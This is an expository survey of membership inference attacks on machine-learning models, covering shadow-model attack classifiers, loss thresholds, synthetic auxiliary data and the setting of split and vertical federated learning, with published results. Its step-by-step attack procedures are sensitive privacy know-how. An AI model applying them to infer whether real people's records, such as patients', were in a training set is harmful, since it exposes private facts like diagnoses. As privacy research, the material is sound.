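# Membership inference attacks with shadow models and their use against split and vertical neural networks

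## Background: membership, split networks and vertically divided data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a machine learning model's training data included a particular record. The attacker usually already has the record, but learning that it was included can itself cause harm. Suppose a hospital trains a model to set drug doses for a disease, using only records from patients who have it. Anyone who learns that Alice's record was in the training set also learns her diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a nearly identical example to motivate their attack on trained classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, cite a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that considers such an inference a confidentiality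 violation.

This definition excludes many other inferences that one can draw from a model. If the hospital's model reveals a link between a visible trait and a genetic risk, anyone can apply that link to people whose data was not used to train the model. Shokri and colleagues set such cases aside, since any model that generalises will reveal facts about a whole population. Membership inference concerns what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

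### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands in for whoever trains the model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the following version.

1. The challenger draws a set of records at random from a population and trains the target model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On one result the challenger picks a record from the training set, a member. On the other the challenger draws a record from the population at large, which will almost always be a non-member.
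4. The attacker receives that record, its label and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

Blind guessing is right half the time, so any success beyond that is leakage. Yeom and colleagues rescale the success rate into a "membership advantage", which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack:

$$\text{advantage} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members.

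The attacker in this game knows the population the records came from and the size of the training set. In the formulation of *SoK* (2022), a survey that writes privacy attacks as games, the attacker also knows the training algorithm. None of this depends on the coin flip, and the challenge record alone gives no information about its result. Yeom and colleagues can therefore attribute any advantage entirely to the model.

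*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same game, with two differences. The non-member is always a record from outside the training set, and the attacker has only query access, or black-box access, which means it can submit records and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal computations. The attacker can also draw fresh records from the population, which many attacks need to train shadow models, imitations of the target whose training sets the attacker knows.

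Both versions assume that the attacker holds the complete record and can pass it through the complete model. Both assumptions are harder to meet in divided networks. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the first assumption and considers an attacker who knows only part of a person's record, such as their age, gender and race. With full white-box access to the model, the attack still did somewhat better than guessing on an image dataset when 40% of the features were missing.

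### Why a model leaks membership

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss on the training records, where loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. The loss on other records falls only to the extent that they resemble the training records. Wang and colleagues describe the result as "loss valleys" around the training points. The simplest attack exploits this by computing the loss on Alice's record and calling her a member if it is below some threshold.

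A model overfits when it performs much better on its training records than on new ones, and the wider that gap, the easier the attack. Yeom and colleagues proved an exact version of this. Let $B$ be the largest value the loss can take, and let the attacker answer "non-member" with probability equal to the record's loss divided by $B$. The attacker then says "non-member" at a rate set by the average loss, which is higher on new records than on training records. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

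$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{average loss on new records} - \text{average loss on training records}}{B}$$

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the attack follows a crude rule: it calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Its advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. One of the models Shokri and colleagues attacked was trained on Google's prediction service to sort shoppers into 100 classes. It was 99.9% accurate on its training records and 65.9% accurate on new ones, so the crude rule has an advantage of 0.34 against it and guesses membership correctly 67% of the time.

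Shokri and colleagues' attack did far better than the crude rule because it used the model's whole list of class probabilities rather than just whether the answer was right. They measured precision, the share of records called members that were members. On the shopping model, their attack reached 0.935, while the crude rule would reach about 0.60. Guessing has a precision of 0.5 because members and non-members were equal in number. Their results for nine Google-trained models appear below in order of the accuracy gap.

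| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| Shopping, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 |
| Shopping, 10 classes | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Shopping, 20 classes | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
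| Shopping, 50 classes | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
| Locations | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |

The gap explains much, but not all, of this column. The hospital model leaked more than a shopping model with a wider gap, and the location model leaked much less than its gap would suggest. Shokri and colleagues point to the type of model and the number of classes, since more outputs give the attacker more information. On the same shopping data, a model trained on Amazon's service had a wider gap (100% against 50.4%) than Google's but leaked less.

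Overfitting is enough for a membership inference attack to work, but an attack can also work without it. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a rigged training algorithm. It uses secret keys to turn each training record into a few extra, random-looking records with random-looking labels, and trains on those as well. An attacker who has the keys converts a target record in the same way, queries the model and checks whether it returns the planted labels. On three image datasets, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 when the networks were large enough, while the networks' accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The digit classifier had almost no gap between training and test accuracy. Because the algorithm was deliberately rigged, the experiment is little guide to how much a well-fitted model leaks when trained normally, but it shows that a small gap does not prove privacy. Such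 a proof needs a limit on how far any single record can change the trained model, which differential privacy provides.

### How researchers score an attack

Three measures recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of correct guesses over equal numbers of members and non-members, with 50% for guessing.
- AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, with 0.5 for guessing.
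- The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members found when the attacker may wrongly accuse only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues argue persuasively for the last of these. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures to 92% test accuracy, with a gap of only 8 points between training and test accuracy, and ran the simple loss-threshold attack on it. The attack was 60% accurate overall. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the likeliest members, its predictions were right 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, they were always right. The attack could therefore identify non-members reliably but not members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% its true-positive rate was 0%.

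Average accuracy can also understate the threat from an attack. An attack that exposes one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that does very slightly better than random guessing on every user can have the same accuracy, but only the first attack is of any use against Alice.

### Split learning

Take a small network of five layers that reads chest X-rays. In ordinary training one machine holds the images, the labels and all five layers. Split learning, which Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed, divides the network between two machines. The hospital, as client, keeps layers 1 and 2, and a server runs layers 3 to 5. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, call the last layer on the client's side the cut layer. One batch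 of images then travels like this:

1. The hospital runs the images through layers 1 and 2. The result is a list of numbers for each image, the cut-layer output.
2. The hospital sends these outputs to the server, together with the labels.
3. The server runs the outputs through layers 3 to 5, obtains predictions and computes the loss against the labels.
4. The server works backwards from the loss, computing gradients, which show how the loss would change with each parameter, and adjusts its own layers.
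5. The server sends the hospital the gradient of the loss with respect to the cut-layer outputs, and nothing else.
6. The hospital carries the calculation back through layers 2 and 1 and adjusts those.

Gupta and Raskar showed that this procedure produces the same network as ordinary training, given the same starting weights and order of data. Running the two halves in sequence is the same computation as running the whole network, and the chain rule lets the backward pass stop at the cut and resume on the other side. When several hospitals take part, they train in turn, and each first fetches the client layers from the hospital that trained last. If the final network is the same, cutting it does not by itself reduce what its predictions reveal about members, though it does change who sees which quantities during training.

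Much of the appeal of split learning is that the client does little computation. Vepakomma and colleagues report a comparison in which 100 clients trained an image classifier, and each client used 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning. The client's share of the network can be very small. *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020) describes a split of DenseNet, a deep image network, that left the first four layers with the client and the rest with the server.

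The server never receives the images or the client's parameters. Gupta and Raskar argued that it could not work out the parameters, because a fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons has so many equivalent orderings that trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. That argument covers only brute-force search. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reconstructing private data, describes attacks in which the server instead trains a stand-in client on its own data, using its own layers to guide the training.

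In the basic design the client sends the labels to the server, which is a problem when a label is a patient's disease status. The U-shaped split avoids this by giving the client the end of the network as well as the beginning. In the X-ray example, the hospital keeps layers 1, 2 and 5, and the server runs only 3 and 4. The hospital sends up its cut-layer output, the server returns the output of layer 4, and the hospital finishes the prediction and computes the loss from labels it never shares. The gradients then follow the same path in reverse. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) note in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* that both the input and the final prediction stay with the client. Each round requires four transfers, compared with two in the basic design.

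Split inference uses only the forward pass. After training, the client computes the cut-layer output for a new image and sends it to the server, which completes the prediction, and they exchange no labels or gradients.

### Vertical federated learning

In split learning the hospital has whole records, whereas vertical federated learning is for parties that each have only part of every record. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank and an online shop in the same city, with largely the same customers. The bank knows the customers' income, spending and credit rating, while the shop knows what they browsed and bought. In a joint table with one row per customer, the two firms would share the rows but own different columns.

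Say they want to predict who will buy a certain product. The shop knows who bought it before, so it holds the labels and is the active party. The bank holds only features and is a passive party. They first match their common customers, usually through a cryptographic protocol that hides the customers they don't share. They can then reuse the five-layer design. Each firm has its own version of layers 1 and 2, called its bottom model, built for its own columns. The shop also runs layers 3 to 5, called the top model.

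A round begins when the shop picks a batch of customers and sends their IDs to the bank, as *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) sets out. The rest follows the general procedure in Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*. The bank feeds its columns $x_{\text{bank}}$ through its bottom model, which has parameters $\theta_{\text{bank}}$, and sends the output $H_{\text{bank}}$ to the shop. The shop computes $H_{\text{shop}}$ from its own columns, joins the two outputs and passes them through the top model $F$, with parameters $\psi$. It compares the prediction with the label $y$ to get the loss:

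$$\ell = L\big(F(H_{\text{bank}}, H_{\text{shop}};\, \psi),\, y\big)$$

The shop adjusts its top model and its own bottom model, then sends the bank the gradient of the loss with respect to the bank's output. The bank combines this with something only it can compute, the way its output depends on its parameters:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_{\text{bank}}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_{\text{bank}}} \cdot \frac{\partial H_{\text{bank}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{bank}}}$$

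With that product the bank can improve its bottom model without seeing the shop's columns, the labels or the top model, and the shop never sees the bank's columns. However, Jin, Rachuri and colleagues point out in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* that the plain protocol discloses every client's full intermediate outputs to whoever runs the top model, and also discloses the gradient for each record. They list membership inference among the remaining threats.

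Liu and colleagues distinguish vertical federated learning systems with a trainable top model from those that combine the parties' outputs with a fixed function. They also describe active parties that have labels but no features and so act as a central server. When such an active party works with a single passive party that owns all the features, the result is basic split learning, which Yao and colleagues therefore treat as a special case of vertical federated learning.

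### The contrast with ordinary federated learning

"Federated learning" without an adjective usually means horizontal federated learning. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two regional banks that record the same things about different customers. Each bank has complete records and trains a complete copy of the model on them. It sends its parameters or gradients to a server, which merges them with the other bank's and sends back the resulting model.

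| | Horizontal federated learning | Split learning | Vertical federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data at each client or party | Whole records of its own people | Whole records of its own people | Some columns for shared people |
| Who sees the labels | Each party, for its own records | Client and server, or the client alone in a U-shaped split | The active party |
| What travels in training | Parameters or gradients of the whole model | Cut-layer outputs and their gradients | Bottom-model outputs and their gradients |
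| Who ends up with the whole model | Every party | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who must take part in a prediction | Any one party | Client and server | All parties |

The fourth row matters most for an attacker on the inside. A bank in a horizontal federation can play the membership game as written, because it can run Alice's record through its own copy of the model. The server in split learning cannot, because it lacks layers 1 and 2 and so has no way to turn Alice's X-ray into the cut-layer output that its own layers take as input. The bank in the vertical case cannot either, because it lacks the top model and half of Alice's columns. However, the split-learning server receives a cut-layer output for every training image in every pass over the data, which an outside attacker never gets. It knows that each of these outputs belongs to a member, but not which image produced it.

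## Training shadow models and an attack classifier

The attack that Shokri and colleagues posted in 2016 and published in 2017 assumes an outsider who can pass a complete record through the complete target model, which a split-learning server cannot do. The model returns a prediction vector containing a confidence value for each class, which is the probability the model assigns to that class. The attacker sees only this vector.

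To train a classifier that separates members from non-members, the attacker needs prediction vectors labeled by membership. The attacker can't label the target's vectors without knowing which records it was trained on. Shadow models can supply labeled vectors because the attacker trains them and knows which records went into each one.

### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with auxiliary data that resembles the target model's training data, and uses it to train shadow models in much the same way as the owner trained the target. If the architecture and training algorithm are known, the attacker copies them. If the target came from a cloud service that hides both, the attacker pays the same service to train the shadow models.

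1. For each of $k$ shadow models, draw two sets of equal size from the auxiliary data, with no records in common: a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train each shadow model on its training set.
3. Query each shadow model with every record in its own training set and every record in its held-out set, and save the prediction vectors.
4. Label a vector "in" if the record came from the training set and "out" if it came from the held-out set.
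5. Pool the vectors from all the shadow models and sort them by the true class of the record.
6. For each class, train an attack model on that class's vectors. It takes a prediction vector and returns the probability that the label is "in".
7. Query the target model with Alice's record and give the resulting vector to the attack model for her true class.

Written out, a record $x$ with true class $y$ contributes one of two kinds of example through shadow model $f_i$:

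$$\big(y,\; f_i(x),\; \text{in}\big)\ \text{ if } x \in D_i^{\text{train}} \qquad\qquad \big(y,\; f_i(x),\; \text{out}\big)\ \text{ if } x \in D_i^{\text{held-out}}$$

The attack relies on the empirical observation that models trained in the same way on similar data tend to behave alike, so a rule that finds members of the shadow training sets should also find members of the target's. In the experiments, the shadow training sets could overlap with each other but never with the target's. Shokri and colleagues consider this the worst case for the attacker, who would do better if the shadow sets shared some data with the target's.

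Any classifier can serve as the attack model. Shokri and colleagues used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. In some experiments, they used Google's prediction service to train both the target model and the attack model.

The attack classifier can also use features other than prediction vectors. Hu and colleagues describe a white-box version in which the attacker also collects each hidden layer's output, the loss, and the gradient of the loss for every layer, and joins them into one vector per record. Steps 1 to 6 otherwise stay the same. This version is closer to what a participant in a divided network sees, though the participant sees only some of these quantities. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, report that in earlier white-box work, gradients improved an attack that already had the predictions, but hidden-layer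 outputs did not.

### Counting the attack model's examples

The shopping data from the background section shows how much material this produces. It covers 197,324 shoppers, each described by 600 yes-or-no features that record whether the person bought a given product. Shokri and colleagues grouped the shoppers into 100 purchasing styles by clustering and trained the target to predict a shopper's style. The target's training set had 10,000 records. They trained 20 shadow models, each with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, which gives

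$$20 \times (10{,}000 + 10{,}000) = 400{,}000 \text{ labelled vectors}, \qquad \frac{400{,}000}{100} = 4{,}000 \text{ per class on average.}$$

An average attack model therefore trains on about 2,000 "in" vectors and 2,000 "out" vectors. But class sizes vary widely, and some classes had fewer than 30 of the target's 10,000 training records. If the shadow sets have the same mix, such a class yields fewer than 30 vectors of each kind per shadow model, and its attack model trains on fewer than 1,200 vectors in all.

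The 400,000 vectors come from the 177,324 shoppers who remain after the target's training and test records are set aside, so each shopper appears a little over twice on average. The same shopper can be "in" for one shadow model and "out" for another. This helps the attacker because the two examples have the same record but different membership.

Training more shadow models produces more examples for the attack classifier but takes more computation. Shokri and colleagues expected the attack to become more accurate as the number of shadow models increased. They used between 10 (for the hospital data) and 100 (for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

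### What the attack model learns

The vectors below are invented. They come from a shopping model with only five classes, and all three shoppers belong to class C.

| Shopper | A | B | C (true class) | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Non-member, classified correctly | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Non-member, classified wrongly | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

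A rule that treats every correctly classified record as a member would wrongly include the correctly classified non-member along with the member. The attack model for class C can do better because, among its roughly 4,000 examples, vectors with nearly all their probability on C are mostly labeled "in", while those that spread it over several classes are mostly labeled "out". It also learns that a vector with 0.96 on B strongly suggests a non-member, since training on that record would have raised the probability of C.

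Training a separate attack model for each class lets each one learn its own boundary between members and non-members, which is useful because classes differ in difficulty. If one purchasing style is easy to recognise, the target model may assign it a probability of 0.96 even for shoppers outside the training data. In a harder class, 0.58 could be typical of members.

Shokri and colleagues checked this explanation by plotting the target models' accuracy and how spread out their prediction vectors were, separately for members and non-members. Where the attack worked, the plots for the two groups differed visibly.

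### Results against Google's and Amazon's services

The best-known results are for the 100-class shopping models, where Shokri and colleagues calculated the attack's precision separately for each class. The median precision was 0.94 against the model from Google's service, 0.74 against a model from Amazon's service in its default configuration, and 0.84 against an Amazon model trained with up to 100 passes over the data instead of 10. Guessing would give a precision of 0.5. Recall, the share of members found, was close to 1 in all three cases. The 94% and 74% reported as "accuracy" in the paper's introduction are these median precisions.

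An attack's overall precision can hide large differences between a model's classes. In the Texas hospital data, where the model predicted a patient's main procedure, how exposed patients were depended on which procedure they had undergone. Overall precision was 0.657, but it was above 0.7 for half of the 100 procedures and above 0.85 for more than 20.

On the photographs, the attack weakened slightly as the training sets grew. Median precision fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for CIFAR-10 as the training set went from 2,500 images to 15,000, and from 1 to 0.97 for CIFAR-100 as it went from 4,600 to 29,540. The classifiers under attack were poor. With the largest training sets, they correctly labelled 60% of new CIFAR-10 images and 20% of new CIFAR-100 images.

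The shopping models in the earlier table leaked more as the number of classes grew. Shokri and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that more classes give the attack more outputs to use. A two-class vector contains only one free number, since its entries sum to 1. The second is that a model with many classes has to retain more information about its training records to tell them apart. But these results can't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the gap between training and test accuracy also widened. The comparison between the photograph collections has the same weakness. With about 200 training images per class in each, the attack did much better on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 model was also more overfitted.

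The evidence that overfitting increases leakage is firmer. Within a single model, attack precision was higher for classes with a wider gap between training and test accuracy. Of the two Amazon models, the more overfitted one leaked more membership information. This relationship held only for models of the same type, as the earlier comparison of Google's and Amazon's services showed.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that a serious attack must succeed against a model whose training and test accuracy differ by no more than 10 percentage points. Three of Shokri and colleagues' nine Google-trained models have a gap that small. They were trained on the census data, the two-class shopping data and the handwritten digits, and the highest attack precision against any of them was 0.517.

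Jebreel and colleagues also object to testing on equal numbers of members and non-members, because a training set is usually a small part of a population. If a fraction $p$ of the people the attacker asks about are members, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Against Google's 100-class shopping model, the attack's overall precision of 0.935 and recall of 0.994 imply a false-positive rate of about 0.07. With $p$ at 10%, the value Jebreel and colleagues use, precision drops to about 0.62, so nearly four in ten of the records the attack labels as members are not members. The right value of $p$ depends on the attacker, and it is well above 10% for someone who already suspects that Alice was treated at the hospital. Still, the 2016 results are strong evidence only about heavily overfitted models.

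### One shadow model, or none

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested whether the attack needed all twenty shadow models and all hundred attack models. They split the auxiliary data in half, trained a single shadow model on one half and held out the other. From each prediction vector they kept only the three highest confidence values, in descending order, and gave them to a single attack model covering all classes.

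This design reached 0.95 precision and 0.95 recall against a CIFAR-100 classifier, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the original design, which used 10 shadow models and 100 attack models. On four other datasets, going from 1 shadow model to 10 made no significant difference. The shadow model also didn't have to match the target exactly. On the 100-class shopping data, precision was 0.86 when the shadow model had half the target's hidden units, batch size and regularisation, and 0.82 when it had double. But the attack worked poorly when the shadow model was a random forest and the target was a neural network, so Salem and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the same data and pooled their outputs.

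Sorting the confidence values discards the class names, so the attack must be relying on how far the highest value stands above the next two. Shokri and colleagues' measurements support this. Against a shopping model they trained themselves, their attack was 92% accurate with either the full vector or only the top three values. It was 66% accurate when the model returned only the top class and 89% accurate when the model also returned that class's probability, so this probability accounts for most of what the attacker gains beyond the label.

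Members' output vectors can have a similar shape even across unrelated tasks. Salem and colleagues trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts and used the resulting attack model against the CIFAR-100 photograph classifier, with 0.94 precision and 0.93 recall. When they plotted the top three values of each vector, the members from both datasets clustered together, as did the non-members. For other pairs, such as the handwritten digits and the 10-class shopping data, there were no clear clusters and the attack did not transfer.

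The CIFAR-100 classifier was an easy target, though. It labelled only 22% of new images correctly, 78 points below its accuracy on training images, so even the crude rule would have a precision of about 0.82 against it. The success of several simplified attacks here is weak evidence of how they would compare on a harder target.

Salem and colleagues also tried an attack with no shadow model and no attack model. It classifies a record as a member if the target model's highest confidence value is above a threshold. The AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets, and using the spread of the confidence vector instead gave almost the same result.

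No single threshold, such as 50%, worked on every dataset. Salem and colleagues instead queried the target with 1,000 random inputs, such as images of random pixels, which they assumed would behave like non-members. They set the threshold at the value that the top 10% of these inputs exceeded. This worked on most of the datasets they tested but did badly on some, including the 10-class shopping data. They could not apply it to census records or newsgroup posts because it was unclear what range random inputs should cover.

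### A threshold on the loss

Yeom and colleagues had already proposed an attack that needs only one query and one comparison. It starts from the general rule that an attacker who knows how large the target model's errors tend to be on members and on non-members does best to guess the group that makes the observed error more likely.

Take a model that predicts a number, such as a drug dose, and suppose that its errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on training records and a larger one, $\sigma_D$, on the population. Small errors are then more likely for members and large errors for non-members. With $r = \sigma_D / \sigma_S$, the two are equally likely when the size of the error is

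$$|\varepsilon| = \sigma_D \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln r}{r^2 - 1}}$$

Suppose errors are typically twice as large on new patients, so $r = 2$. The dividing line is then at 1.36 times $\sigma_S$. About 83% of members and about 50% of non-members fall inside it, which gives the attacker an advantage of roughly 0.32. If $r$ is close to 1, the two curves nearly coincide and the advantage is close to zero.

For classifiers, Yeom and colleagues replaced the error with the loss and used the average training loss, which developers often publish, as the threshold. They tested the attack on image classifiers they trained themselves and compared its precision with Shokri and colleagues' published figures, so the comparison is rough. The attack's recall was above 0.99 throughout.

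| Training data | Loss threshold | Shadow models and attack classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

A classifier's loss usually depends only on the probability it gives to the true class, so that probability accounts for most of the attack's success. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how training distributes a model's parameters, the best possible attack depends on the model only through its loss, so seeing the parameters as well would not help. A single loss threshold can still fall well short of the best attack, as the CIFAR-100 row shows.

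The probability of the true class equals the highest probability when the model is right but not when it is wrong, as the invented shoppers from earlier show. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities in a vector are. Lower values of the last three measures suggest membership.

| Shopper | Highest confidence | Entropy | Loss | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
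| Non-member, classified correctly | 0.58 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Non-member, classified wrongly | 0.96 | 0.22 | 4.61 | 7.65 |

Highest confidence and entropy can't separate the member from the wrongly classified non-member, and neither can Salem and colleagues' attack model, since the sorted values are identical. The loss separates them easily, but the attacker has to know the record's true class to compute it. Modified entropy is Song and Mittal's repair, which builds in the true class $y$:

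$$(1 - p_y)\log\frac{1}{p_y} \;+\; \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \log\frac{1}{1 - p_i}$$

It approaches zero only when the model is both confident and right. In their tests, it always did better than ordinary entropy.

### Why shadow models survived

Even if a threshold on one number does nearly as well as a trained classifier, an attacker may still need shadow models to choose the threshold. Yeom and colleagues' rule requires the attacker to know the size of the target's errors on members and non-members, but owners often publish only one figure. Yeom and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows the training algorithm can draw fresh training sets, train models on them and measure the errors. These models are shadow models, used here to set a threshold rather than to produce examples for a classifier.

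Song and Mittal developed this approach by setting a separate threshold for each class, which they found always beat a single threshold for all classes. They tested it on models protected by two published defences. The defences' developers had measured attack accuracies of 50.1% to 51.6% using neural-network attack classifiers. Simple measures with thresholds from shadow models reached 58.6% to 74.2% against the same defences. Song and Mittal think that badly chosen settings, such as the number of hidden layers, can make a neural attack classifier weaker than it should be. A threshold attack doesn't require choosing these settings.

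Using a single loss threshold for all records can fail badly. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes an experiment on the text dataset RCV1X in which roughly a third of the non-members had a loss of exactly zero. Any threshold that identified some members also misclassified all of those non-members as members, and the attack's precision never exceeded about 58%. Shokri and colleagues' attack reached 91% on the same data. Setting a separate threshold for each class improved the loss attack, which suggests that Shokri and colleagues' attack worked well partly because it treated classes separately.

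An attacker may be able to set a threshold without training shadow models. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) presents an attack that uses population data instead, and that matches or beats the shadow-model threshold with much less computation. The paper also notes that the shadow-model threshold is limited because it is chosen to work well on a random record and a random model, rather than on Alice's record and the target model in particular.

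Shadow models can address that too, by showing how models respond to Alice's own record when they have and haven't trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues uses this idea. It requires more than one shadow model. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, ran the attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier with 4 shadow models and with 128. Using 128 raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 34% to 55%, but increased the training time from 1 hour to nearly 31.

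Bai and colleagues also found that the best shadow models produced outputs like the target's, differed from one another and each had a different training subset. Deleting some of a trained model's weights is a quick way to make extra copies, but it did not work well because the copies either stopped behaving like the target or added little that was new. Their own method trains the shadow models together and lets them share parts of a network. In the CIFAR-100 test, it cut the training time to about 4 hours, with a true-positive rate of 53%.

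## The auxiliary data and labels the attacker needs

To train shadow models as Shokri and colleagues did, the attacker needs thousands of records like Alice's, each with its true class. A real attacker may have only a few, or many that nobody has labelled. How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Attackers use them for three jobs:

- training shadow models on the target's task, which takes a class for every auxiliary record
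- computing a record's loss, or any other measure built on the probability of the true class
- choosing the attack model or threshold that belongs to the record's class.

Training shadow models is the part of the attack that doesn't require true labels. The attacker can query the target with an unlabelled record and use the target's predicted class as the training label, since a shadow model should imitate the target, including its mistakes.

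The attacker needs the true class to compute a useful loss, because a loss computed with the predicted class is no more informative than the highest confidence value. In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, Li and Zhang (2021) compared the loss, highest confidence and entropy on two photograph collections, and the loss gave the best AUC on both. The attacker also needs the true class to choose a per-class attack model, but can avoid this by training one attack model for all classes, as Salem and colleagues did.

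In the membership game, the attacker gets Alice's label along with her record. This is often realistic, because someone who has her hospital record can usually find the label, her main procedure, in it. Labels for the auxiliary records are harder to get. Insiders in a divided network may not have even Alice's label, although a passive party can sometimes recover labels, and a split-learning server can train a stand-in client without any.

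### Where the records come from

Shokri and colleagues tested several substitutes for accurate real records, including location records with errors added to simulate an attacker with imperfect data. Each record had 446 yes-or-no entries, taken from public Foursquare check-ins, showing which areas and kinds of place in Bangkok a person had visited. They altered 10% or 20% of the entries at random before training the shadow models. The attack's precision was 0.678 with clean records, 0.666 with 10% noise and 0.613 with 20%, while recall stayed at 0.98 or above. This is a fairly mild test, because random errors don't change which people are in the data.

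An attacker with no records may still know some statistics, such as the share of shoppers who buy each product. For the 100-class shopping model, Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 artificial shoppers by choosing whether each one bought each of 600 products, independently and at the product's known frequency. This removes every correlation between products, so an artificial shopper who buys nappies is no more likely than the others to buy baby food.

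With neither records nor statistics, the attacker can search for records that the target classifies confidently, on the assumption that they resemble its training data. Shokri and colleagues used a hill-climbing procedure, with these settings for the shopping data:

1. Pick a class and start from a random record, with every possible value of each feature equally likely.
2. Query the target with the record. Accept it if the probability of the chosen class is at least as high as for the last accepted record, and otherwise reject it.
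3. If the accepted record's probability is above 0.2 and the chosen class is the target's top class, add the record to the synthetic data with a chance equal to that probability. If it goes in, stop.
4. Otherwise, change $k$ randomly chosen features of the last accepted record and return to step 2. At the start, $k$ is 128.
5. After more than 10 rejections in a row, halve $k$, but never go below 4. This narrows the search around the best record so far.

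Each synthetic record comes with its class, so the attacker needs no separate labels to train shadow models. Shokri and colleagues produced 30,000 records at an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million queries in total.

The target model's predictions are fairly confident for all of these records. Shokri and colleagues point out that the attack model still can't learn only to spot confident predictions, because the records held out from each shadow model come from the same search as its training records. The attack model has to learn how a shadow model's outputs on its training records differ from its outputs on other records of the same kind.

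The table compares the three sources on the shopping model. The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall, with equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Shadow training data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.07 | 96% |
| Feature frequencies | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.26 | 87% |
| Synthesis by querying | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.06 | 73% |

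The attack using data synthesized by querying the target model had 90% precision, which Shokri and colleagues describe as accuracy in their introduction. It missed almost half of the members and was less accurate overall than the attack based on feature frequencies. The comparison is slightly uneven because the query-based attack used 8 shadow models and the others used 20.

Precision was below 0.1 for a few classes, each of which made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data. The target was trained on too few examples of these classes to classify them confidently, so the search could not find good examples of them. Shokri and colleagues also warn that the search may fail on high-resolution images because there are far more possible inputs.

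Salem and colleagues object that so many queries are very expensive when a service charges for each one. Their own attack trains a shadow model on an unrelated dataset and queries the target only about the records being tested. However, it works only for some pairs of datasets, and an attacker who knows no members of the target's training set can't easily tell in advance which pairs will work.

### Using the target's predictions as labels

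Unlabelled records are often easier to get than labelled ones, and the attacker can use the target model to label them. Li and Zhang did this in their transfer attack, against a target that returns only its predicted class. The attacker queries the target with every auxiliary record and trains a shadow model on the records and their predicted classes. To test Alice's record, the attacker runs it through the shadow model, computes the loss against her true class, and calls her a member if the loss is below a threshold. The attacker needs a true label only for the record being tested.

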